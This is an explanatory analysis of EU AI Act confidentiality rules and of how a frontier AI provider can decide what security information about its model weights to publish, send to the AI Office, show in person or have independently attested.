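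The provider can also measure how much a leak would help an attacker by giving its security file to some of its testers and comparing how long they take with and without it. If one team needs 18 days to find the storage system and an equally skilled team with the file needs four, the file saves an attacker about two weeks, though two teams are too few for a precise estimate. If only the team with the file reaches the dummy weights, the provider may have been relying on secrecy where it needed a stronger control. The provider can't realistically use this test to measure a rise from 5% to 8% in the chance of success, since that would take roughly a thousand attempts with the file and a thousand without.

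## Confidentiality duties on the AI Office and their limits

The AI Office can also disclose documents lawfully. National authorities, foreign regulators, journalists and companies facing a fine all have different ways to request material that the European Commission holds, which may include a provider's security file. Article 78 of the AI Act restricts disclosure in each case but does not rule it out.

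### What Article 78 protects

Article 78(1) obliges the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in doing so. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, they must protect in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
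- the effective implementation of the Act, for example through inspections and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

A description of how the provider protects Model X's weights is confidential business information. It may also concern public security if a thief could use the model to attack hospitals or power grids.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive makes exceptions to the protection of trade secrets, including for journalism and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. An official who told a newspaper that a provider had faked its test results might be able to rely on these exceptions. Publishing server names would be much harder to defend because they expose no wrongdoing.

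Article 78 requires everyone it covers to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so it applies alongside the EU's law on public access to documents and doesn't override it.

Articles 53(7) and 55(3) expressly extend Article 78's confidentiality protection to general-purpose models. Article 53(7) covers information that authorities obtain under the duties of all providers of such models, and Article 55(3) covers information obtained under the additional duties for systemic-risk models, including security. Parts of Article 78 mention only AI systems, so without these two provisions a provider might have to argue that its Model Report is covered.

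Under Article 113(b) of the EU AI Act, Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, the day the providers' own duties began. The Future of Life Institute's page wrongly gives the date as 2 August 2026. Article 78 therefore protects whatever providers sent the AI Office in the year between those dates. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers left the article's wording unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

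### Asking for little, guarding it and deleting it

Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. To find out whether the register of Model X's weights is accurate, an official needs only the result of a check, so the provider can fairly object to a request for all 400 locations. If the result looks suspicious, the locations may become necessary. The limit doesn't cover information the provider volunteers, such as its network diagram.

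The authorities must also protect the data with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". The Act doesn't define "adequate" here either. A signatory has to describe its defences to the AI Office but has no right to be told how the Office will protect that information. It can still ask before it sends anything.

Finally, the authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it, but they could need it for a long time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation for evaluations and fines, gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the five years start when the breach ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

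The AI Office could therefore argue that it needs a security file for a decade. If the chance of a leak were 2% a year, the chance over ten years would be about 18%, although a file that old would describe few systems still in use. A provider could suggest that the Office delete the file and keep only its own conclusions and a digital fingerprint of the file. If a dispute arose, the provider could produce its own copy, which the Office could check against the fingerprint. Article 78 doesn't require the Office to confirm a deletion, so the provider should ask for confirmation that covers backups too.

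### Other authorities that may receive documents

National authorities can obtain some of a provider's documents through the AI Office. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories supply a model's technical documentation if the Office requests it for a national authority that strictly needs it, for example to check a high-risk product that another company has built on the model. The documentation needn't describe the model's defences, but it does cover its architecture. The *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* restates every recipient's duty to keep the information confidential and secure, but a small national authority may not be able to protect it as well as the Commission can.

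Article 78(3) gives stronger protection to law enforcement, immigration and asylum authorities that develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves. The technical documentation stays on their premises, and only supervisors with a suitable security clearance may read it. The same arrangement would suit a register of model weights, but frontier developers have no right to it.

Article 78(4) leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. If Model X's testers found a flaw in storage software that other developers also use, the Commission could warn those developers, but a careless warning might reveal whose system the testers found it in.

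Article 78(5) also allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The article doesn't require them to ask the provider or even to tell it. A provider worried about a particular country should say so when it hands over the file, because it may not get another chance.

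### Professional secrecy

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids people who work for the EU's institutions from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, especially information about companies. This duty continues after they leave their jobs.

The EU's General Court set out three conditions for this protection in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006). The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interests at stake must deserve protection. Model X's alert thresholds would meet all three. A control the provider has already described on its blog would fail the first.

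The independent experts the Commission appoints to examine models must also comply with Article 339. The duty gives all these people a strong reason to keep quiet, but it can't stop an intruder from copying the file.

### Could a journalist obtain a Model Report?

Regulation 1049/2001 lets any EU citizen, and any person or company resident or registered in the EU, request documents that the Commission holds. Applicants don't have to give a reason, so a competitor with an office in Dublin can ask as easily as a journalist. Once the Commission releases a document to one applicant, the document is in effect public.

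The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security, and no public interest in disclosure can override this exception. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Public security is therefore the safest ground for withholding the alert threshold on Model X's storage, provided the Commission can explain why a theft would endanger the public and not just the company. If the exceptions cover only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

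When someone requests access to documents, the Commission normally has to assess each one individually, but the Court of Justice has allowed it to presume that certain categories are confidential. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* cites two cases in which the Court did so, *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* on state aid and *Agrofert* on mergers. In both fields, special rules already limited who could consult the Commission's file, and a general right of access would have made those rules pointless. An applicant may try to rebut the presumption, but must do so without seeing the document.

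In December 2024, the Commission adopted a standing list of categories of documents it presumes to be confidential. The list included procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on large technology companies, although no court had recognised a presumption for either. That entry doesn't mention the AI Act. But Privacy International also found internal guidance under which the Commission refuses access to documents from some kinds of ongoing inquiry even where the courts have "not (yet)" established a presumption. A request for the file of an AI Act investigation might well be refused on the same basis. ClientEarth's *Request for Internal Review* contests the new rules.

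The closest precedent for a Model Report concerns the social media platform X. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess each year the risks they create. X's first report reached the Commission in September 2023, and a journalist requested it two weeks later. The Commission refused, first to protect X's commercial interests and later also to protect an investigation it had since opened. It relied on a general presumption against disclosure and did not assess whether the report itself could be released. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed in May that this was maladministration.

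The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, argued mainly that the DSA requires platforms to publish these reports, so a platform can't expect everything in them to remain secret. This argument is much weaker for a Model Report, because the Code provides for publishing only a summary. The Ombudsman also argued that the Commission must make its own assessment even if the company doesn't reply when consulted, and that scrutinising how a company deals with serious risks is a public interest, not a private one. These two arguments apply to both kinds of report.

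The Ombudsman's findings don't bind the Commission, which rejected her recommendation in the X case, and they haven't stopped similar refusals. The European Ombudsman's *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application* (2026) announced another finding of maladministration in November. A court could order the Commission to assess a Model Report properly, but it is unclear whether courts would extend the presumption to AI Act documents. Even after an individual assessment, a journalist would probably get almost nothing from the security part of a Model Report, but might get some of the rest.

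People have already requested documents about the AI Act, mostly policy papers:

| Request | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Trade department's correspondence about the proposed Act, 2023 | The Commission found 14 documents, released three in full and seven with personal data removed, and withheld two entirely |
| Consultation papers for guidelines on the Act | The applicant marked the request as successful |
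| An AI Office presentation to members of the European Parliament, 2025 | Released after the Commission extended its deadline by 15 working days |
| All responses to the consultation on general-purpose AI | Unclear |

The first request took the longest. The applicant, a non-governmental organisation, waited about four months for an initial decision, and the case ended only in November 2024, when the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) recorded a settlement. Lanamäki made the second request (*Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*), and Veale made the last (*All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*). The presentation is available in *AI Act presentation* (2025) on AsktheEU, a website where people file such requests in public. These outcomes are a poor guide to what would happen to a Model Report,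 which contains far more sensitive material.

AsktheEU's *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment* (2024) may be a better guide. It records an applicant's challenge to the Commission's refusal to release two of Wikipedia's risk reports. The Commission had cited commercial interests, although a non-profit foundation runs Wikipedia.

Even an unsuccessful access request can give a document more readers. Each Commission department handles its own initial applications, but a central team handles requests for review. The European Commission (2025) counted 641 of these requests for review in 2024. If the applicant complains, the Ombudsman may also want to see the document. In the X case, the European Commission sent the Ombudsman a copy of the report. If a provider puts its most sensitive details in a separate document, it is easier to keep them from people who only need to read the rest.

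### What a company facing a fine may see

The Commission must open its file to a company it proposes to fine so that the company can defend itself against the evidence, but only after sending the company its preliminary findings. Article 8 of the procedural regulation creates two levels of access. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names the company gives the Commission in advance, may normally see every document on the file without redactions.

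Those documents can come from other companies. Suppose the Commission proposes to fine the provider of Model Y for weak security, and that provider argues that nobody could have introduced confidential computing sooner. The Commission might ask Model X's provider how it did so and put the answer on the file. Model Y's outside experts could then read how Model X's data centres work.

The experts must not share the documents with anyone who hasn't signed the terms of disclosure, or use them for anything except these proceedings and related cases. They can't be employees of the accused company when the Commission sets the terms. But if they join that company or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the three years after it, the regulation only requires them to tell the Commission, confirm that they no longer have access and promise to keep the secrets. An engineer who has studied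 how Model X is protected could therefore take a job with a competitor and still remember what she read after returning the documents.

Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. If eight outsiders each have an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 3.9%. Including the AI Office's 2% brings the total to 5.9%, close to the 6.7% at which sharing stopped reducing the risk in the original example. It is nearly three times the 2% limit for a file that includes server names. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that a file safe enough to send to the AI Office may not be safe enough to share with eight more people.

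The Commission can reduce this risk by letting the outsiders read some documents only on its own premises. In exceptional circumstances, it can also withhold all or part of a document, even from the named outsiders, if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance for the defence. The location of an unrepaired flaw in Model X seems a good candidate for withholding, since it would hardly help Model Y's provider defend itself.

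### Marking what is confidential

A provider can't rely on the Commission to recognise every dangerous detail. Under Article 9 of the procedural regulation, the Commission may require a company to identify its confidential information, justify each claim, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each redaction. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

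The provider of Model X might mark its file like this:

| Information removed | Justification | Description in the redacted version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert at 50 gigabytes a day | A thief could copy slightly less and avoid detection | "Size of transfer that triggers an alert" |
| Names of the two people who approve access | Criminals could bribe or threaten them | "Names of two employees; their roles remain visible" |
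| Location of three unrepaired flaws | An intruder could use them until the repairs on 30 September | "Location of three flaws; severity and deadlines remain visible" |
| The whole chapter on penetration tests | "Commercially sensitive" | "Test results" |

The first three entries explain how someone could use the information, and the third also gives a date after which the claim can lapse. The fourth would probably fail, because the chapter surely contains some harmless information, such as the dates of the tests. If it does, the provider may have to justify its redactions again, this time under a deadline.

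The Commission may decide that it can disclose something the provider has marked as confidential, either because the information isn't confidential or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It must then tell the provider, which has one week to object, starting on the next working day. The Commission can extend deadlines it sets itself, but the regulation fixes this one, so the provider shouldn't count on an extension.

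If the provider objects, the Commission may still decide to disclose the information, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the provider of its decision. During that week, the provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime. A provider that waits for the notice before looking for a lawyer and an engineer who understands the document will probably run out of time.

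### Material obtained before proceedings open

Article 9 protects documents that the Commission obtains "for the purposes of proceedings opened" with a view to a possible fine. Much of a security file reaches the AI Office before any such proceedings. Signatories submit their Model Reports when they place a model on the market, and the Commission may demand information without opening proceedings. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

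Article 78 and professional secrecy protect this earlier material from the start, but the provider may lack procedural rights, particularly the right to a week's notice before disclosure.

If proceedings open later, the Commission may place the Model Report on the file, and the named outsiders can then ask to read it. The rules on marking probably apply once the report is on the file, because other parts of Article 9 cover documents "in its file" without mentioning when the Commission obtained them, but the wording is unclear enough that a lawyer could argue the opposite. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by marking and justifying confidential passages when it first submits a document, and by asking the AI Office to confirm in writing that it will give notice before any disclosure.

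Under Article 9(2), a company that volunteers documents during proceedings agrees that the Commission may grant access to them under Article 8. The safeguards in Article 8 still apply, but the company can't insist that nobody outside the Commission sees the documents. The Commission's regulation doesn't settle whether a Model Report submitted under a voluntary code counts as voluntary.

### What a provider can do after a leak

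Article 340 of the Treaty requires the EU to pay for damage that its institutions or staff cause in their work. The provider would have to prove that there was a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, and that the breach directly caused actual damage.

In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality to an informant and must compensate him. In 1973, Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had secretly given the Commission evidence of the company's anti-competitive practices. The Commission later passed on documents from which the company could identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. The Court made Adams bear half of the damage, partly because he hadn't warned the Commission that the documents could identify him. A provider that fails to mark a passage that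 would be dangerous to disclose could likewise have its compensation reduced.

The case would be harder to win after a theft of model weights. A break-in at the AI Office doesn't prove that its security was inadequate, because a well-funded state may defeat good defences. The thief might also have got in without the file, or stolen the provider's own copy. Small differences between each recipient's copy could help identify which one leaked, but they wouldn't prove that the thief needed it.

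Even if the provider proves everything and a court awards it the EUR 200 million it spent on training Model X, the thief still has a working model and can copy it as often as he likes. The award doesn't compensate people harmed by his use of the model, and no EU court can delete files on a computer in a country that ignores its judgments. The possibility of damages gives the Commission a reason to be careful, but the provider should decide what to share as if a leak had no remedy.

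### When companies claim too much

Critics of these rules have the opposite worry, that companies will call ordinary information secret to avoid scrutiny. Ian Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, argued in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that under the AI Act a company can obstruct or delay enforcement merely by asserting a trade secret, while regulators have to show that disclosure is "strictly necessary".

This misreads Article 78. The words "strictly necessary" limit what authorities may request, not what they may disclose. The article requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, but it does not give companies a right to withhold it. A provider could still cite the phrase to dispute a request and delay complying, so part of the concern remains.

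Gauci also relied on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice about a company that refused to explain its automated credit assessments. The Court held that the company couldn't decide for itself that trade secrecy justified the refusal, and that an authority or a court has to weigh the competing interests. The case concerned data protection, but the Court is unlikely to let an AI provider make that decision for itself either.

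He proposed giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. The procedural regulation, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, partly provides for this by letting the Commission set deadlines, but it does not fix their length.

Industry has sometimes obtained more secrecy than security justifies. Privacy International reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed nearly identical amendments to EU rules on data centres, and that the Commission adopted their text almost word for word. Under the rules, the environmental performance of each data centre is now confidential. In September 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports had challenged this secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. A data centre's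 water consumption might reveal something about its size to a competitor, but would hardly help anyone steal a model.

Authorities can also claim too much confidentiality. When Privacy International requested documents about mergers, the Commission withheld even documents about its communications with the group.

Overclaiming does less harm to the AI Office's own review than these examples suggest, because the official sees the marked passages anyway. It mainly harms researchers, customers and companies defending themselves against a fine, who see only the redacted version. It also takes up the official's time. If a provider marks all 300 pages of its file, she has to find the ten that would help a thief, and she may miss one. She could start by checking 20 marked passages against the provider's public documents. If half are already public, she has good reason to demand a separate justification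 for each of the others.

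## Choosing what to hand over, to whom and by what route

Marking a passage as confidential limits what the Commission may do with it after receiving it. The provider first has to decide whether to send the passage at all, how much detail to include, and whether an official could learn the same thing without keeping a copy.

### What a signatory must send

Measure 7.7 of the European Commission's Code rules out redactions in the Model Report unless a national security law requires them. The provider of Model X therefore can't black out the threshold at which its storage raises an alert, even though a thief could use that number. But the Code doesn't require the report to include it. Signatories have to give a "description" of their security measures and of how these meet the Security Goal, so their main choice is how much detail to include.

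A company can write a less detailed report without redacting anything, but the difference can be small. Signatories must send an update within five business days of confirming it, and the glossary defines "confirmed" as having received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. If the board approves a 200-page report with server names in it and the AI Office receives 150 pages without them, the missing 50 pages would look very much like a redaction. It is safer to write one version at the right level of detail, have management approve it and send exactly that. The server names can stay in a separate document, which the report should mention so the official knows it exists.

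The national security exception covers only redactions that the law requires, not those it merely permits. It might apply if a government had classified details of a defence it helped a company build. A company can't use the exception just because it considers its network diagram a matter of national security.

The AI Office may not receive any account of how a company protects its model until three weeks after the model goes on sale. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, but it needn't describe the security measures.

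Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions, and each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. Over two years the AI Office could collect five versions. A thief who read an entry such as "added a monthly alert because slow transfers went unnoticed" would learn about a weakness that other systems may still have. "Strengthened monitoring of outgoing transfers" is enough for the changelog if the provider is ready to explain more when asked by an official.

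### What a public summary can leave out

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They remove anything whose publication would weaken their defences. They may also remove sensitive commercial information, though commercial sensitivity is never a ground for cutting the confidential version. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safety and security measures.

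US securities law makes a similar distinction. A rule adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2023 requires listed companies to publicly report a material cybersecurity incident, normally within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical detail about their response, systems or vulnerabilities that would impede the response or repair. The SEC had also proposed requiring companies to disclose whether they had finished the repairs, but dropped this from the final rule.

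The SEC's exemption covers details that would hamper the response to one incident, whereas a signatory may remove from its public summary anything that would make its defences less effective if disclosed. But investors see only the public disclosure, while the AI Office also gets a confidential report. Large cuts to the public summary are therefore easier to accept, provided the confidential report is complete. They could still prevent outside researchers from spotting a mistake.

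Companies have so far published more about their general frameworks than about the security of particular models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released on 28 May, is both the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the Code and the document that California's frontier AI law requires. Under the Code, a Framework covers a company's processes and the measures it would need once a model reached a certain level of risk. A reader can learn from such a document what controls the company has planned, but would need a summary of the Model Report to find out whether they were working when a particular model went on sale.

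The other leading developers have comparable documents. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers the protection of model weights, among other things. Anthropic says on its page of voluntary commitments that it uses the framework for California's law "and other regulatory requirements". Google updated Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. Google DeepMind also publishes safety reports on individual models, with its evaluation results and plans for reducing risks.

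Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is closer to a useful public summary of security. It lists ten controls and withholds caveats on six of them, without naming the six. The count is informative for readers but of little use to a thief, who would still have to try all ten. A short description of each cut, such as "systems that this control doesn't yet cover", would have made the redactions easier to trust.

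The provider of Model X could publish something like this:

> Two employees must approve every request to open Model X's weights, and the storage system limits how fast data can leave. In 2026, outside testers spent 12 weeks trying to steal a dummy file. The security team took nearly three weeks to notice them and stopped the transfer when the testers had copied about a tenth of the file. The company has fixed all the severe flaws the testers found. This summary leaves out system names, alert settings and the limits of the test.

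The limits of the test have to be cut because they include a data centre that nobody tested. The company might also want to cut "nearly three weeks", though embarrassment seems a likelier motive than security. That figure would help a thief only a little, because it describes the team as it was in May and the company has presumably improved its monitoring since.

### Sorting the file

Beyond what the Code requires, every item in the security file can go into one of four groups. The provider can publish it, send it to the AI Office, show it to an official without leaving a copy, or keep it and have an independent party attest to what it contains. These steps sort most items:

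1. Check whether the Code requires the item in the Model Report or the Commission has formally requested it. If so, it goes to the AI Office in at least the required detail, and the remaining steps apply only to additional detail.
2. Ask what an attacker could do with the item if he also had everything the provider has sent before. If there is no specific answer, the provider can publish it.
3. Write down the question that the item would answer for the official. Send her the least detailed version that still answers it.
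4. See whether the remaining detail is useful only to someone who can compare it with the real systems. If the official could make that comparison in a day or two with the company's engineers at hand, show it to her.
5. If the comparison would take weeks or need access to many systems, keep the item and have an independent party do the work and report the result to the AI Office.

Most items end up in more than one group, because different versions of them suit different readers. For Model X the result might be as follows:

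| Item | Publish | Send to the AI Office | Show without leaving a copy | Keep, with independent attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security Goal | The kinds of attackers it covers | All of it, with the reasons | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| List of controls | One line on each main control | Every control, with its scope, start date and measured results | A live demonstration of a few | Whether they worked all year |
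| Network diagram | Nothing | A simplified version without real names | The full diagram | That both versions match the network |
| Register of weights | That it exists | The number of copies, errors and corrections | Twenty entries of the official's choosing | The result of checking all 400 |
| Alert settings | Nothing | That fast and slow transfers both raise an alert, with drill results | Nothing more | That the settings work as described |
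| Unrepaired findings | At most the total | Severity, date of discovery and deadline for repair | Technical details, if a repair is late | That the list is complete and the ratings are fair |

The Security Goal is the easiest of the six to hand over. A foreign intelligence service that read it might learn that the goal doesn't cover states, but this would hardly change its plans, since Anthropic has already publicly acknowledged that no frontier developer can stop the most capable state attackers.

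For the network diagram, the provider can replace each machine's name with a role, such as "storage A" or "gateway 1". The official can still see that no path leads from an office laptop to the weights. The auditor keeps, on the company's premises, the list that matches roles to machines, so he can confirm next year that "gateway 1" is still the same machine.

Withholding alert settings may not keep them secret, because people can sometimes calculate them from other figures. If an official asks how long a thief would need to copy all the weights without raising an alert, and the provider answers "ten months", anyone who knows that the file is one terabyte can work out that the limit is about 100 gigabytes a month. "More than six months" would answer the official's question nearly as well while revealing less about the limit.

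When a provider leaves out the location of an unrepaired flaw, it must take care that the omission doesn't make the rest of the report false. If such a flaw lets an ordinary employee, acting alone, open the weights, the measures don't currently meet the Security Goal. If the provider claimed otherwise in its Model Report, the report would be wrong even if it gave the flaw's severity correctly. The provider has to admit the gap and state when it expects to close it.

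When a provider can't decide between two groups, it makes sense to begin with the more restrictive one, because it can later send a document it has only shown but can't take back one it has sent. This caution causes the official delay and extra work, so she may fairly ask for a date by which the provider will reconsider.

A company that hasn't signed the Code can sort its file in the same way, although Measure 7.7 doesn't bind it.

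### The channel the AI Office has chosen

Measure 7.7 mentions two ways of giving the AI Office access to a Model Report: a public link, or "a sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office". The European Commission has since specified EU SEND as the channel. According to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, providers "must use the EU SEND platform" for documents related to their obligations, including Model Reports, serious incident reports, and the reports in which non-signatories explain how they intend to comply.

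EU SEND is a web platform for sending documents to the European Commission, whose competition department has used it since November 2023. According to the department's *EU SEND* page, the platform encrypts messages, uses checksums to detect whether a file changed in transit, requires a second login factor and keeps a record of each exchange. These features protect a file from interception, but they don't protect it after an official has downloaded it.

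The competition department's limits also suggest that the platform is better suited to reports than to large sets of logs. One transmission can hold 4 gigabytes in up to 500 files of no more than 100 megabytes each, which is ample for a Model Report. If Model X's storage produced 60 gigabytes of access logs in six months, the provider would need at least 15 transmissions under those limits, another reason to let somebody inspect the logs where they are.

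The department doesn't accept zip files, so a provider can't use an encrypted archive to add its own layer of protection. It also doesn't open links in the message field or count the linked documents as part of a submission. The Code allows signatories to supply outside audit reports through links, but attaching them is safer. The AI Office may apply different limits, which a provider should check before the submission date.

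Who can open the AI Office's inbox matters as much as the encryption. EU SEND replaced an older platform called eTrustEx, which carried files between organisations or parts of them. According to a European Commission user guide (2019), every user in the receiving party could see all the messages sent to it. EU SEND may work differently. A provider can ask how many people will have access, whether the platform deletes its copy after download, and where the file goes next. If 40 people share the inbox and three will assess the security file, the provider could ask for a separate inbox for those three.

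### Signatures, deadlines and delivery by hand

The 2026 procedural regulation, which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, has its own rules on sending documents. It covers evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. A routine Model Report probably falls outside it, but the broad wording of Article 14 leaves some doubt, and a provider loses little by following both sets of rules.

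Article 14 makes digital transmission the norm and requires at least one qualified electronic signature on each document. This signature identifies the signer through a certificate from a company that an EU country supervises, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A provider based in California may have no employee with such a certificate. It should arrange one early, because the signer must first prove her identity, and a deadline may already be running by the time the provider needs the signature.

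A document counts as received on the day the European Commission sends an acknowledgement, which may be later than the day the provider submitted it. It doesn't count as received if the Commission can't open it, can't verify the signature or finds malware in it. The Commission must then tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

The rule on malware could surprise a provider, because a penetration tester's report may include the code used to break in, and a virus scanner could well flag it. The provider should remove the code before sending the report. An official can't safely run it at her desk anyway, and it is the part an attacker would most like to have.

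Providers usually can't bring their most sensitive documents to Brussels in person, even if they would prefer to. Article 14 allows registered mail only when exceptional circumstances make digital transmission "impossible or exceedingly difficult", and hand delivery only when the same is true of registered mail. A long power failure might qualify. General distrust of EU SEND probably wouldn't, although the argument would be stronger during an attack on the platform. The competition department accepts external hard drives for submissions over 4 gigabytes, so the Commission isn't opposed to physical delivery in principle.

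Article 14 also provides for information supplied continuously, for example through a software interface. The Commission sets the method and duration, and it may first invite the provider to suggest an alternative. The provider of Model X could offer a daily count of requests to access the weights, broken down by outcome, so that officials could notice a sudden rise without seeing employees' names.

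### Which markings a company's file can carry

The European Commission has separate rules for classified information and for sensitive information that is not classified. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443* (2015) puts everything covered by professional secrecy in the sensitive category. Most of a provider's security file therefore belongs there on arrival, even if nobody labels it. Only people with a "need to know" may have such information, and an official who loses or compromises it may face disciplinary action.

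The Commission adds a security marking only when it considers one necessary. The marking carries handling instructions that the Commission's Director-General for Human Resources and Security has approved. The company can print "confidential" on every page, but it can't apply the Commission's marking itself. It can ask for the marking in the covering letter.

Other EU bodies' rules suggest what a marking changes in practice. Under the European Labour Authority's instructions for its SENSITIVE marking (ELA, 2024), staff may handle marked documents only on properly secured office equipment, not on personal devices. Each document should come with the instructions or a link to them. The agency that runs the EU's large border and justice databases has a marking called LIMITED BASIC. Under eu-LISA (2019), documents with this marking were to be shared only with people who needed to know their contents,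 and were not to be published. The decision refers to a Commission notice of March 2019 on marking this kind of information. These rules help careful officials avoid mistakes, but they don't protect against an intruder in the network, who can find marked documents by searching for the word "sensitive".

EU classified information has four levels. The lowest, EU RESTRICTED, covers information whose disclosure could be disadvantageous to the interests of the EU or a member state, and the highest, EU TOP SECRET, covers information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to their essential interests. A map of the defences around a model that could help attack power grids might well qualify for one of the lower levels.

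A company can't classify its own file, because the European Commission's *Basic Principles and Minimum Standards* defines the "originator" of classified information as an EU body, a state or an international organisation. Two indirect routes seem possible. First, a member state could classify a document about a company's defences and pass it to the Commission, which would have to protect it at the equivalent EU level. Second, Commission officials may classify what they write themselves. The Commission's *Creating CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET UE/EU SECRET Information* requires staff who draft a document from information at these levels to consider whether it needs classifying. A comparison of the weaknesses at all the leading developers would be a good candidate for classification, because a collection can deserve a higher level than any of its parts.

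Classification has drawbacks for the provider as well. If classified information leaks, the Commission must take appropriate steps to inform the originator, which by definition isn't the company, so the provider would need a separate written promise that the AI Office will tell it about a leak. From EU CONFIDENTIAL upwards, readers also need a security clearance. If only one of the AI Office's network specialists has one, the file will be safer but the review will be much less likely to find a flaw. For most security files, a SENSITIVE marking and a short list of named readers seem a better compromise.

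### Reading rooms, screens and site visits

If the provider shows the AI Office a document without handing it over, the Office has no copy to lose. Nobody can obtain the document through an access request either, because these requests cover only documents that the Commission holds. Notes taken by the official who views it do count as documents, so she should leave out anything she wouldn't want in a file.

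Signatories can use this method for the more detailed material behind the Model Report, but not for the report itself. The AI Office chooses how it gets the "access" described in Measure 7.7, and it has chosen EU SEND, so showing it the report in a reading room would not be enough.

| Method | Main cost | Publicly known use with a frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading room | Travel, and about ten hours to read 300 pages | Anthropic has let METR read text that it withheld from the public, though not necessarily in such a room |
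| Supervised screen access | A few hours of an engineer's time per session | None known |
| Site visit | Travel, perhaps to another continent, and an escort | None known for checking the protection of weights |
| Hardware attestation | Recent chips and probably months of engineering | Google offers it to users of some Gemini services, not to regulators |
| Cryptographic commitment | Almost nothing | None known for a security file |

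In a reading room, the official reads documents on a computer without a network connection, while somebody makes sure she doesn't photograph the screen. The provider could rent a room in Brussels and send an engineer with an encrypted laptop. The official learns what the documents contain, but not whether they are true.

The Commission used to require companies in cartel cases to visit its premises to see specially protected documents, such as the statements in which other companies confessed. In September 2022 it upgraded an online platform so that companies could read these documents from their own offices, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission upgrades eLeniency platform for online access*. The AI Office might likewise find reading rooms too slow for regular use and prefer view-only access over a secure connection, which is quicker but gives attackers a connection to target.

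With supervised screen access, the official tells an engineer what to open and watches him operate the real system. This is better evidence than a document because it shows the system as it is that day. The engineer could still be showing her a copy the company prepared, but she can make that harder by asking for something nobody could have prepared. For example, she could invent a file name, have the engineer save dummy weights under it without registering the file, and return after the next weekly scan to see whether the scan found it.

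A site visit is the natural way to check physical security. An official can see whether guards stop a stranger at the door, whether the cabinets are locked and whether the number of servers matches the diagram, but not what data is moving through the cables. If the provider rents space in a data centre, the data centre's operator must also agree to the visit.

In all of these, the company chooses the room, the screen and the escort, and the official may have only a few hours. She can't take the document to a colleague who knows more about storage systems. If a dispute arises two years later, the AI Office will have her notes but not the document. The official and the provider should both sign a short record of what she saw, with the date and the version. A cryptographic commitment can then establish which document it was.

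### Hardware attestation

Confidential computing includes a proof of which software a machine is running, and somebody far away can check it. This proof is called attestation, though it has nothing to do with the document that banks receive after a supervised red-team exercise. It usually works like this:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading.
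2. The person checking sends the machine a random number.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have.
4. The person checking verifies the signature through the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

The random number prevents the machine from replaying an earlier answer. If the check succeeds, the official knows that a genuine chip reported approved software at that moment, without needing a server name or a password.

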